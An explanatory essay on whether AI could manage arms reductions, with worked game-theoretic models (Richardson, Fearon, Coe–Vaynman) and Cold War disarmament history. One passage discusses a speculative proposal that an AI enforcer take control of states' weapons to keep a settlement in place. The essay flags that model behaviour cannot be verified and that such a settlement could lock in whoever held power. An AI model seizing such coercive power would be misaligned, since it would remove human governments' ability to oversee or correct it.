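# AI-Managed Reductions in Armed Forces and the Prospects for Algorithmic Arms Control

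## What would it mean for AI to manage a reduction of armed forces?

Algorithmic arms control is the idea that rival states could let software do much of the work of limiting their weapons, such as watching for violations, negotiating terms, timing the cuts and perhaps punishing cheating. The software could be as limited as a program that sorts satellite photographs for a human inspector, or as powerful as an AI that commands its own weapons and uses them against any government that breaks the deal. Its role matters because an argument that holds for one of these systems can fail completely for the other. The older vocabulary of arms control, much of which comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, is also useful.

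### The older vocabulary

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, deployment or use of weapons. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* treats it as cooperation between rivals who each expect the other to reciprocate, and calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron. By that definition, the disarmament that the United Nations forced on Iraq in the 1990s was not arms control. Arms control also does not have to reduce anything. In 1972, in the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union held their ballistic missile launchers at the numbers they already had.

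Disarmament is the reduction of weapons or forces, sometimes to zero. For example, the 1997 Ottawa Convention requires its members to destroy their stocks of antipersonnel landmines. By 2007 it had 155 members, not including the United States, Russia or China. Disarmament and arms control overlap. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) was arms control between two rivals, and it also committed them to cut their deployed strategic nuclear weapons by 30 to 40 per cent.

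Verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests, for example, detects tremors and tries to tell a weak explosion from a distant earthquake. Schörnig (2022), in *AI for Arms Control*, gives verification two fairly modest aims that fall short of certainty: to make cheating too burdensome to be attractive, and to give warning while there is still time to react.

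*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight, ranging from independent inspection through self-reporting and consultation to none. Nearly 40 per cent had none. (A heading in the piece gives this as 40 per cent of all regulated weapons, which a count of treaties cannot show.) Wan and colleagues found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which, the US–Russian treaty New START, expired in February 2026. They attribute the gap to political choice. If they are right, better detection software would make it harder for states to blame technical limits for leaving out inspection, but they might still choose to leave it out.

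Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces the theory to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *Strategy of Conflict*. If one side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, the weaker side has a reason to fire early. The stronger side can see this, so it has a reason to fire even earlier, and the pressure builds even if neither side wanted a war. In a mild case in August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and dispersed the planes.

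Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more weapons. It was missing in early 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, until then content with a small long-range force, learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. This seems to be partly why he sent missiles to Cuba and ordered a major build-up at home. Acton argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same phenomenon on different timescales, because a state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes or spend years adding to them. Crisis stability and arms-race stability together are usually called strategic stability. In June 1990 the superpowers jointly defined strategic stability more narrowly, as the lack of any incentive to conduct a nuclear strike (Troitskiy 2021).

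### Observer, adviser, scheduler, enforcer

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each own 1,000 missile launchers and agree to cut them by a tenth a year. This agreement is ambiguous. If a tenth means a tenth of the original stock, each side cuts 100 launchers a year and has none left after ten years. If it means a tenth of whatever remains, each side has 900 after the first year, then 810, then 729, and about 349 after ten years, and never reaches zero. Under both readings, each side must cut 100 launchers in the first year.

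As an observer, the software collects and interprets evidence. It compares this month's images of A's missile bases with last month's, reads A's procurement notices in the original language, and reports to B that A has 917 launchers where the treaty allows 900. Officials in B decide what to make of that. Most practical work so far has been on this role. The course unit *Arms control and EDT* (emerging disruptive technologies) cites a 1987 volume on arms and artificial intelligence that already discussed it. Schörnig describes trial projects in which analysts trained software to tell copper mills from uranium mills, or to spot small arms in X-ray pictures of shipping containers. Even this role gives the software some power. If the count is uncertain by 2 per cent, the margin is 18 launchers, nearly a fifth of a year's cut, and the 17 extra launchers could be a violation or a miscount.

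An AI adviser or mediator makes proposals that both governments are free to ignore. Suppose country A keeps its launchers in silos, country B mounts its launchers on trucks, and each thinks the other's type should be dismantled first. The software could consider both sides' priorities, draft several dismantling schedules that each might accept, and suggest how to count a truck that is being repaired. Climate diplomacy offers a weak precedent. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes work in Bonn with a tool from the company ComplexChaos, which uses OpenAI's models to simplify complicated material. Some of the praise in the article comes from OpenAI, and helping delegates understand their papers is very different from settling a dispute between nuclear powers.

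A scheduler has authority over timing. Both governments have promised in advance to follow its orders, so it can order A to scrap ten launchers by the end of the month, hold back B's order until A's ten are gone, and then start on the next lot. The two readings of "a tenth" matter here. Suppose B makes a full year's cut on time and A does not. In the first year, this leaves A with 1,000 launchers to B's 900 under either reading. Under flat cuts of 100, missing only the ninth year's cut leaves A with 200 to B's 100, and missing only the tenth leaves A with 100 to B's none. Under cuts of a tenth of the remainder, missing one round never gives A a better ratio than ten to nine. A person could work out either timetable on paper. The case for software is that it could revise the timetable daily as evidence comes in, but both governments would have to agree in advance to revisions they have not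 seen.

An enforcer imposes a penalty when a party breaks the schedule. Existing treaties don't ensure that this happens. *Arms Control and Arms Race* credits the strategist Fred Iklé with the classic statement of the problem: catching a cheat and punishing one are separate problems, and nothing in a treaty makes the punishment automatic. The states that are willing and able to act decide for themselves whether to do so. Even an observer that counted launchers perfectly would not change that. A weak enforcer might automatically release B from its next cut whenever A misses one, but this would only move both back toward arming.

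In the strongest version, the AI enforcer controls the weapons. *Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative post on the forum LessWrong that credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, describes rivals who use AIs to negotiate a settlement and then give up "hard power", roughly the ability to coerce by force. The enforcer would then keep the settlement in place indefinitely. The post compares this to life inside a state, where people sign contracts with strangers because a court will punish whoever defaults, and notes that the American states once created such an enforcer over themselves. Under this arrangement, neither A nor B could rebuild its launchers against the system's will. The post acknowledges that inspecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) does not reveal how the model will behave, and that a permanent settlement could lock in the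 aims of whoever held power when it was made. It supports its central claim, that an AI could plausibly come with guarantees no human institution can offer, only by analogy. A narrower proposal, *Treaty-Following AI*, concerns AI agents that obey their own state except where an order would breach a designated treaty.

An AI system manages a reduction of armed forces if it has authority to schedule, check or enforce the agreed cuts. A system that only advises does not qualify, and one that observes qualifies only if the treaty makes its count binding. Making the count binding takes only a small change of wording, but it greatly increases what the software can do to a country.

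Schörnig wants AI to support human inspectors for the foreseeable future and rejects autonomous verification even as an ultimate goal. AI has improved enormously since 2022, so the reasons for caution that were based on weak software are now less persuasive. But two of the reasons have little to do with how capable the software is: governments may refuse to accept a verdict that nobody can explain, and complex software in a rival's monitoring system makes it easy to hide spyware.

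### Control by means of AI and control of AI

All of this is arms control by means of AI, in which software helps limit weapons such as missiles, tanks or ships. It differs from arms control of AI, which limits the software itself. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) is about arms control of AI. It calls for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and for automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

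The labels do not keep the two apart. "Algorithmic disarmament" sounds like disarmament by algorithm, but Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, use it for the control of AI models. They score a model's risk as

R = α·log₁₀(C) + β·D + γ·A

where C is the scale of computation, D the sensitivity of the data, A the model's autonomy, and the Greek letters are weights. The score sorts models into legal tiers, and outside monitors then audit them. Nothing in the formula counts a missile. The two subjects do meet at one point, because A and B would want some such audit of any managing system before they obeyed it.

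### What the cuts are for

Someone has to give an AI system that manages reductions a more precise goal than "arms control." Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes, each based on a different theory of why wars start. People who blame the arms industry and the ways of thinking it spreads want disarmament, which shrinks arsenals and the institutions behind them. People who blame certain weapons, especially those that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, want stability, and will keep or even add weapons that make attack less tempting. People who blame certain states want advantage, through limits that restrict dangerous states more than peaceful ones. Maurer finds the historical evidence too mixed to settle which theory is right.

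The same schedule of reductions can serve one purpose and defeat another. Suppose half of each side's 1,000 launchers are in fixed silos, which an accurate missile can hit, and half are on submarines, which are hard to find. If both sides scrap the submarine launchers first, the totals fall on time and disarmament advances, but each side is left with the half of its force that tempts the other to strike first. Scrapping the silo launchers first gives the same totals and reduces the pressure to strike first in a crisis. If one side also has good missile defences, every equal cut leaves the other with fewer missiles to get past them, so a symmetrical treaty favours the side with the defences.

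Cuts to one type of weapon can also shift the rivalry to another. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 reduced the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan. *Arms Control and Arms Race* lists a shift of money and attention to aircraft carriers among the treaty's effects, with grave consequences for the Pacific war that followed. Software that counted only battleships would have recorded the reductions but missed the shift to carriers.

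Human negotiators have sometimes reached agreement without resolving the conflict of purposes. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence bases each, later reduced to one. In Maurer's account, American diplomats wanted the treaty because defences upset deterrence. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted it because they expected the United States to build the better system eventually, could not yet get the money from Congress, and hoped to hold the Soviets back in the meantime. The treaty therefore left research legal, and officials who thought like Laird insisted on an exit clause. In the 1980s, campaigners for nuclear disarmament came to support the treaty too. It lasted until the United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001, by which time those who had supported it to gain an advantage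 no longer saw one in it.

Two governments can sign the same treaty for opposite reasons, but it is hard to see how a scheduling program could rely on that kind of misunderstanding. A program that decides which launchers to remove first needs an objective, a stated quantity to improve, and the governments might well refuse to sign the same one. They could fall back on a fixed rule, such as removing the oldest launchers first, though this would still favour one side less visibly.

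### The size of what there is to reduce

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) reports that world military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion, the highest figure it has recorded.

| | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Real change from 2024 | Share of GDP | Share of world spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,887 | +2.9% | 2.5% | 100% |
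| United States | 954 | −7.5% | 3.1% | 33% |
| China (estimate) | 336 | +7.4% | 1.7% | 12% |
| Russia (estimate) | 190 | +5.9% | 7.5% | 6.6% |

The fall in American spending came mainly from a sharp cut in military aid, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. It does not mean that the United States has begun to disarm. China's spending has now risen for 31 consecutive years. Russia's figure is the hardest to check because about 79 per cent of its national defence budget is classified. A treaty that capped budgets instead of weapons would immediately face this verification problem.

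Together the three countries spent $1,480 billion. A tenth of that is $148 billion, more than the military budget of Germany, the fourth-largest spender. Cutting launchers by a tenth would save far less, because most military spending goes on other things. The Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, is one of the world's larger weapons programmes, but in 2025 it cost $9.9 billion, about 1 per cent of American military spending.

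## Why do rival states keep arming when both could save by stopping?

If two rivals cut their forces in the same proportion, the military balance between them stays roughly the same and both save money, yet states have mostly kept arming. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, estimate that less than half of the world's military spending in 2016 would have been enough to lift everyone above $1.90 a day, supply every missing malaria net, treat everyone with HIV and raise the world's research spending by half.

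### The security dilemma and Richardson's equations

The best-known explanation is the security dilemma, which John Herz described in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in 1978. No higher authority holds states to their promises, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. A state that buys weapons only to protect itself therefore cannot prove that it will never attack with them. Its neighbour feels less safe and buys weapons too, and the first state then faces the stronger neighbour it had feared. This can happen even if neither state wants anything the other has.

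Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to put this spiral into mathematics while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for two countries with arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two stocks of arms grow. The reaction rates k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", which measures how much a country's existing arms slow further arming because they cost so much. He called g and h "grievance", a constant push to arm that would remain even if the rival had no arms.

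Suppose the two countries are alike, with fatigue of 1 and grievance of 10. If each has arms x and reaction rate k, their arms stop growing when x = kx + 10, or x = 10/(1 − k). With a reaction rate of 0.5, both settle at 20. With a rate of 0.9, they settle at 100, five times as high, although the grievance is the same. At a rate of 1, their arms never level off and each side adds 10 units per period, while above 1 the growth accelerates.

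The equations also show why a one-off cut might not last. Suppose both countries are in equilibrium at 20 and a treaty halves their stocks overnight. Each side's arms then start growing at 0.5 × 10 − 10 + 10 = 5 per period and gradually return towards 20. They will stay lower only if the reaction rate, the fatigue or the grievance changes.

Smith notes that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even when each pair would be stable alone. If each country reacts at 0.6 to each of the others, any two alone would settle at 25. With all three, each faces a combined reaction rate of 1.2, and their arms grow without limit. This is a problem for plans to reach an agreement between the United States and Russia first and bring in China later.

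The model has done less well at describing real arms races. Richardson fitted it to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth he found as support. But spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry drove it from within, or if both countries were reacting to a third. Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They do not account for the possibility that two governments will foresee the spiral and negotiate.

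### Why don't they strike a bargain?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments that think before acting still go to war. Suppose two states dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the full amount. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than a war. More generally, if the first state would win with probability p, and war would cost the first state cA and the second cB (as shares of the stake), both prefer any settlement that gives the first state a share between p − cA and p + cB.

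The result requires only the mild assumptions that leaders are not compulsive gamblers and that the stake can be divided. It means that mutual fear or the absence of a world government is not enough to explain a war. Explaining a war also requires identifying what kept the two sides from finding a bargain or from trusting that it would hold.

Arming poses the same puzzle as war. Weapons help a state get better terms in its disputes, but they cost money. If two states can foresee the terms they would reach after an arms race, they could agree to those terms now and save the money. Fearon found three possible obstacles to a bargain that would avoid war, and each has a counterpart in arming.

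Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. If both sides in the $100 dispute feel certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy them. Sharing what they know could correct this, but each has a reason to bluff and sometimes a reason to conceal its strength. In early 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would not have believed mere announcements, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. In an arms negotiation, a state with hidden strength may refuse equal cuts that look fair to everyone else, and it cannot explain why without revealing that strength.

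A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal but one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose that whoever attacks first in the $100 dispute wins three times in four. Attacking first is then worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55. A settlement would have to offer each side at least $55 to prevent an attack, but there is only $100 to share. Fearon doubts that leaders often face so pure a case and thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. He considers it more common for a declining state to start a preventive war because a rising one cannot promise to stay moderate once it is strong. Arming creates this kind of rise. A state that builds new missiles can demand better terms afterwards, so its rival has little reason to trust a promise not to build them.

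The third obstacle is a stake that cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three obstacles, because states can usually add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. This obstacle should also matter less for arms reductions, because missile launchers are easy to divide.

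### A model in which inspection can hurt

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states refuse to open themselves fully to inspection. They think fear of secret cheating, the simpler explanation many people would give, cannot be the whole reason states keep arming, because a state can let its rival inspect. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other.

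The model has two states, which I will call the monitor and the armer.

In each period, the monitor and the armer divide disputed issues worth 1 unit. The monitor can offer a division or take costly action against the armer, such as an invasion, sanctions or a build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat all of these actions as "conflict", which ends the game. If the monitor makes an offer, the armer decides whether to be open or closed to inspection, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, the monitor learns of it. If it fails, the monitor might notice the attempt, and the armer can try again.

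| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the next period relative to this one | δ | 0.9 |
| Chance that one period's arming succeeds | λ | 0.2 |
| Cost of one period's arming | k | 0.1 |
| Chance of detecting a failed attempt, closed / open | τ / τ′ | to be found |
| Monitor's value from conflict: closed / open / after arming | M / M′ / M₁ | 6 / to be found / 1 |
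| Armer's value from conflict: closed / open / after arming | A / A′ / A₁ | 3 / varies / 8 |

Openness makes detection more likely, so τ′ is at least as high as τ. It may also show the monitor where the armer is weak, so M′ is at least as high as M, and A′ is no higher than A.

Without a deal, the armer stays closed and invests in arms, and the monitor either tolerates this or resorts to conflict (Proposition 1). In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that the armer stays closed to protect its chances in a conflict, not to hide its intention to arm, which both sides already know.

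A deal without inspections (Proposition 2) is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(A₁ − V) − k

V is what the arming state gets without a deal. S is the surplus, the total value of the game, 1/(1 − δ), minus what both sides get without a deal. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance that a build-up succeeds times the gain from success, minus the cost of the build-up. The left-hand side is the most the monitor can take from a cheater, times the chance that the cheating is detected. The condition sets a minimum level of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This minimum rises when arming is faster or has a larger effect. This is why a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, where a few hidden bombs would matter far more.

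A deal with inspections (Proposition 3) has to meet two conditions. One is the inequality above with τ′ in place of τ. If inspections have made conflict more attractive to the monitor than having no deal, the payoffs M′ and A′ also replace the no-deal payoffs. The other condition is

1 + δM′ − k + δ[λA₁ + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Either side can abandon an open deal. The monitor can use what its inspectors have learned to attack, an option worth M′ next period. The armer can shut the inspectors out and start arming. If these two options are together worth more than everything there is to share, no division keeps both sides in the deal. This sets a maximum for M′, and so for openness, called the security requirement. A deal with inspections exists only if some level of openness is high enough for the monitor and low enough for the armer.

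If openness revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitor would see a violation immediately and respond as it would have without a deal, and until then both sides would save money. The appendix shows that, in a version of the model where both states can arm and inspect, no mutual deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either one.

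### The example worked through

With δ at 0.9, the disputed issues are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Conflict before arming gives the monitor 6 and the armer 3, and destroys the remaining 1.

Without a deal, the armer can expect about 4.79 from repeated attempts at arming if the monitor leaves it alone. The monitor will not accept less than the 6 it could get from conflict. These amounts add up to 10.79, but only 9.64 is available after the expected cost of arming, so the monitor chooses conflict. The armer's payoff without a deal, V, is therefore 3, and the surplus from a deal is 10 − 6 − 3 = 1.

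For a deal without inspections, the temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.8. The condition becomes 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) ≥ 0.8, so τ must be at least 0.86. This means the monitor has to catch about six in seven failed attempts in the period when they happen, using only its own satellites and spies.

If it cannot, the armer has to admit inspectors. Shutting them out and arming is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3) = 3.5 to the armer. Subtracting this and the current period's 1 unit from the total of 10 leaves 5.5 to keep the monitor from attacking. The monitor's conflict value after inspections, M′, can therefore be at most 5.5 / 0.9 = 6.11. Suppose inspections raise the monitor's conflict value from 6 to 6.05 and lower the armer's from 3 to 2.95. The deal survives if the inspectors catch at least 87 per cent of failed attempts. If inspections raise the monitor's value to 6.2,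 the deal fails even with perfect detection.

The margin of 0.11 is less than 2 per cent of what conflict was originally worth to the monitor. Other numbers would give a wider margin, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real pair of states. But the example shows that inspections can make a deal unsafe even if they give the monitor nothing decisive.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

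Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three groups of cases. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and parts of its weapons work became known only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

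Only very intrusive inspections would have been enough to verify that Iraq had disarmed, but the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also guarded him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

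The tapes make this the most direct evidence for the theory. But the trade-off may not have been the only obstacle to a deal, since Washington was already seeking to overthrow the government, which gave it reason to doubt that it would gain anything by complying.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of a new one, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Air forces and armies were harder to monitor, because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers and conscription let a country enlarge its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked limits on them, as the Allies had done in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. But Britain, which had guaranteed France against German attack in the Treaty of Locarno, did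 not want anyone to see how low its stocks had fallen. Ministers feared that the "bareness of the cupboard" would make the guarantee look worthless. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the British and American records for the alternative explanation that the powers had simply chosen to limit offensive weapons.

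In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they could not accept such inspections either. The two countries signed SALT I in 1972 without on-site inspections. By then satellites could reliably count missile silos, though not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. Better detection had made a deal possible, but the comparison is imperfect because the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, which gave it another reason to refuse.

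Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles carried on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised how much this would let Soviet inspectors see in the United States, including stealth technology and radar. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast-cereal factory to inspection.

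In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the two sides settled on a narrower arrangement. The Soviet Union built its banned SS-20 missile in the same plant as the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could distinguish them without anyone opening the canister. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans thought the chance of detection was high enough.

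Moscow's assessment changed too. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders concluded that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment, and overruled him. This fits the theory, since the leaders now thought inspections were safe. It also shows that the severity of the trade-off depends partly on who judges it, as another Soviet leadership might have considered the same inspections dangerous.

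According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings make up almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races in which the trade-off came up, not how much arming the trade-off caused. They conclude only that the trade-off probably explains a substantial share of the failures.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, looked for a similar pattern across 24 kinds of weapon technology. They asked how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, which affects how much monitoring a treaty needs. They also asked how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which affects how much else an inspector would see. Long-range ballistic missiles are distinctive and have few other uses, so they are comparatively easy to limit. Military nuclear technology is hard to tell apart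 from its civilian form, but it is used in a fairly narrow sector, and states have accepted intensive inspections there. Warships and aircraft are easier to distinguish but more widely used, and treaties on them have relied on national intelligence or limited access. Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons are both hard to distinguish and widely used, and almost no agreements cover them.

### Other explanations

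Some scholars think states arm for reasons that have little to do with their rivals. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites, called the action-reaction account dubious at best and traced arms races to each country's own armaments policy. On this view, arms firms, military services and the politicians who depend on them keep spending up and would oppose even a perfectly verified treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block treaties only because the trade-off rules out the inspections that would satisfy them. This reply is convincing for hawks who worry about cheating, but it does not account for opposition from legislators who want to keep a shipyard open.

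Other scholars point to a belief in nuclear superiority. James Cameron found that this belief made American leaders less willing to limit their forces during the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, and could bargain for a treaty that preserves its lead. But the weaker side would also have to sign that treaty and agree about who was ahead.

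Maurer identified the search for advantage as one of the purposes of arms control. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the great powers today are not seriously open to a deal, so the technical problems of inspection hardly arise yet. Each fears that looking eager will invite demands for concessions on other issues. American officials would not want to help Russia in Ukraine in exchange for arms control, and some Russian officials would rather keep arms control as a bargaining chip. Leaders also see little harm in having no agreement, since nothing like the Cuban Missile Crisis has frightened them.

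Some of this fits into the model. If leaders underestimate the cost of conflict, the surplus from a deal looks smaller. If both sides in the example think conflict would destroy 0.9 instead of 1, and each values conflict 0.05 more highly, a deal without inspections needs detection of 0.97 instead of 0.86. The haggling is harder to fit, because in the model both states know all the payoffs and the monitor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so nobody gains by holding out. Coe and Vaynman regard this simplification as harmless because they only ask whether a surplus exists. If Weisiger is right, states could fail to agree on a treaty even when there is a surplus.

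### Which of these quantities could AI change?

AI would most obviously help by raising τ, the chance that a state detects cheating without the other's help. Software that searched satellite images and procurement records more thoroughly could make a deal possible without inspections, as satellites did for SALT I. False alarms would reduce this benefit. The model mostly leaves them out, but Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Cheaper monitoring would matter much less, since inspectors already cost very little compared with weapons or war.

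AI could also make it easier to arm. If it speeds up weapons research, λ rises. If it cuts the cost of production, k falls. If it makes new weapons more decisive, A₁ rises. Each change increases the detection that a deal without inspections needs:

| Change to the example | Detection needed without inspections |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| Cost of arming falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Value of having armed rises from 8 to 8.5 | 0.99 |
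| Chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.25 | No level is enough |
| Value of having armed falls from 8 to 7 | 0.61 |

The fourth row only appears to contradict the result that enough monitoring always permits a deal when openness is harmless. That result assumes periods so short that the monitor can react before much arming has happened. With a one-in-four chance of success in each period, the armer often finishes before anyone can respond, even if detection is perfect. Faster warning and decisions would shorten the period and so lower that chance. The last row shows the effect of a less ambitious treaty, which lets each side keep enough weapons to reduce the gain from cheating.

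Deals with inspections depend mainly on M′, which AI could raise or lower. Software that reported only whether a state was complying, and kept everything else from the other side, would keep M′ close to M. But with good software, the inspecting side could learn more from each inspection by combining a few harmless-looking readings with what it already knows. As Vaynman argued in 2021, technology that improves monitoring can improve spying too. In the example, a rise in M′ from 6.05 to 6.2 is enough to end the deal.

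In Richardson's terms, cheaper weapons mean less fatigue. With a reaction rate of 0.9 and grievance of 10, lowering fatigue from 1 to 0.95 doubles the level where arms settle from 100 to 200, and lowering it to 0.9 starts a runaway race. Software could reduce private information, one of Fearon's obstacles, if it gave both sides the same picture of their forces, or increase it if more of a country's strength lay in software that outsiders cannot count. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as states compete over advanced AI.

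A managing system might also ease the commitment problem directly. If the monitor could bind itself never to exploit what its inspectors learned, the armer would no longer need to fear a high M′. Treaty-following AI is one proposal for binding a state in this way. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party that sees everything and reveals only whether the armer is complying. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the third party is impartial and that the other side has not penetrated it. After the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq, a government might reasonably doubt the second.

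## What happened when governments and mathematicians tried to plan disarmament before AI?

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each published a timetable for abolishing their armed forces. A few years later, the American arms control agency hired leading game theorists to study how such cuts might proceed. This work eliminated no missiles, but it produced schedules, inspection schemes and theorems that still matter if software does the scheduling and inspecting.

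The planners had little earlier work to build on. In his introduction to *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, the engineer Jerome Wiesner complained that even the secret literature contained little on the subject. Wiesner, who soon became President Kennedy's science adviser, wanted governments to start without first demanding "a blueprint to completion". Less than two years later, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), which planned disarmament through to the end of national armies.

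### General and complete disarmament

The American plan followed talks between John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin. In September 1961 they agreed on eight principles, which appear in the United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977). Countries would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for order at home, and would supply troops to a United Nations peace force. They would disarm in stages with fixed time limits, and no stage could give anyone a military advantage. International inspectors could go wherever they needed to, and no government could veto a visit. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, played down what they had agreed, telling the White House that "it is not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to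 the United Nations*.

The Soviet government submitted a draft treaty to a new eighteen-nation committee in Geneva in March 1962, and the United States followed with its outline in April.

| | Soviet draft, as amended by September 1962 | American outline |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | Five years (at first four) | Six years for two stages, then an agreed period |
| Nuclear missiles and bombers, first stage | All, except a few intercontinental missiles (at first no exceptions) | 30% |
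| Conventional arms, first stage | 30% | 30% |
| Conventional arms, second stage | 35% of the original stock | Half of what remains |
| American and Soviet troops after the first stage | 1.9 million each | 2.1 million each |

The Soviet and American plans had come to propose the same percentage cuts in tanks, artillery and other conventional arms. The second stage of the American outline cut half of the 70 per cent left after the first, which is 35 per cent of the original stock. The Soviet draft was faster, allowing 18 months for the first stage and 24 for the second, while the American outline allowed three years for each.

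The American outline also required each side to move a tenth of its original stock into internationally supervised depots in each of the first three years, and only then destroy the weapons or convert them to civilian use. Both sides' weapons would therefore be out of service before either side gave any of them up permanently. A country could still build new weapons within a quota if it scrapped an extra old one for each. For the larger missiles and aircraft, total destructive power also had to fall by a tenth a year, so no country could replace ten small missiles with nine big ones.

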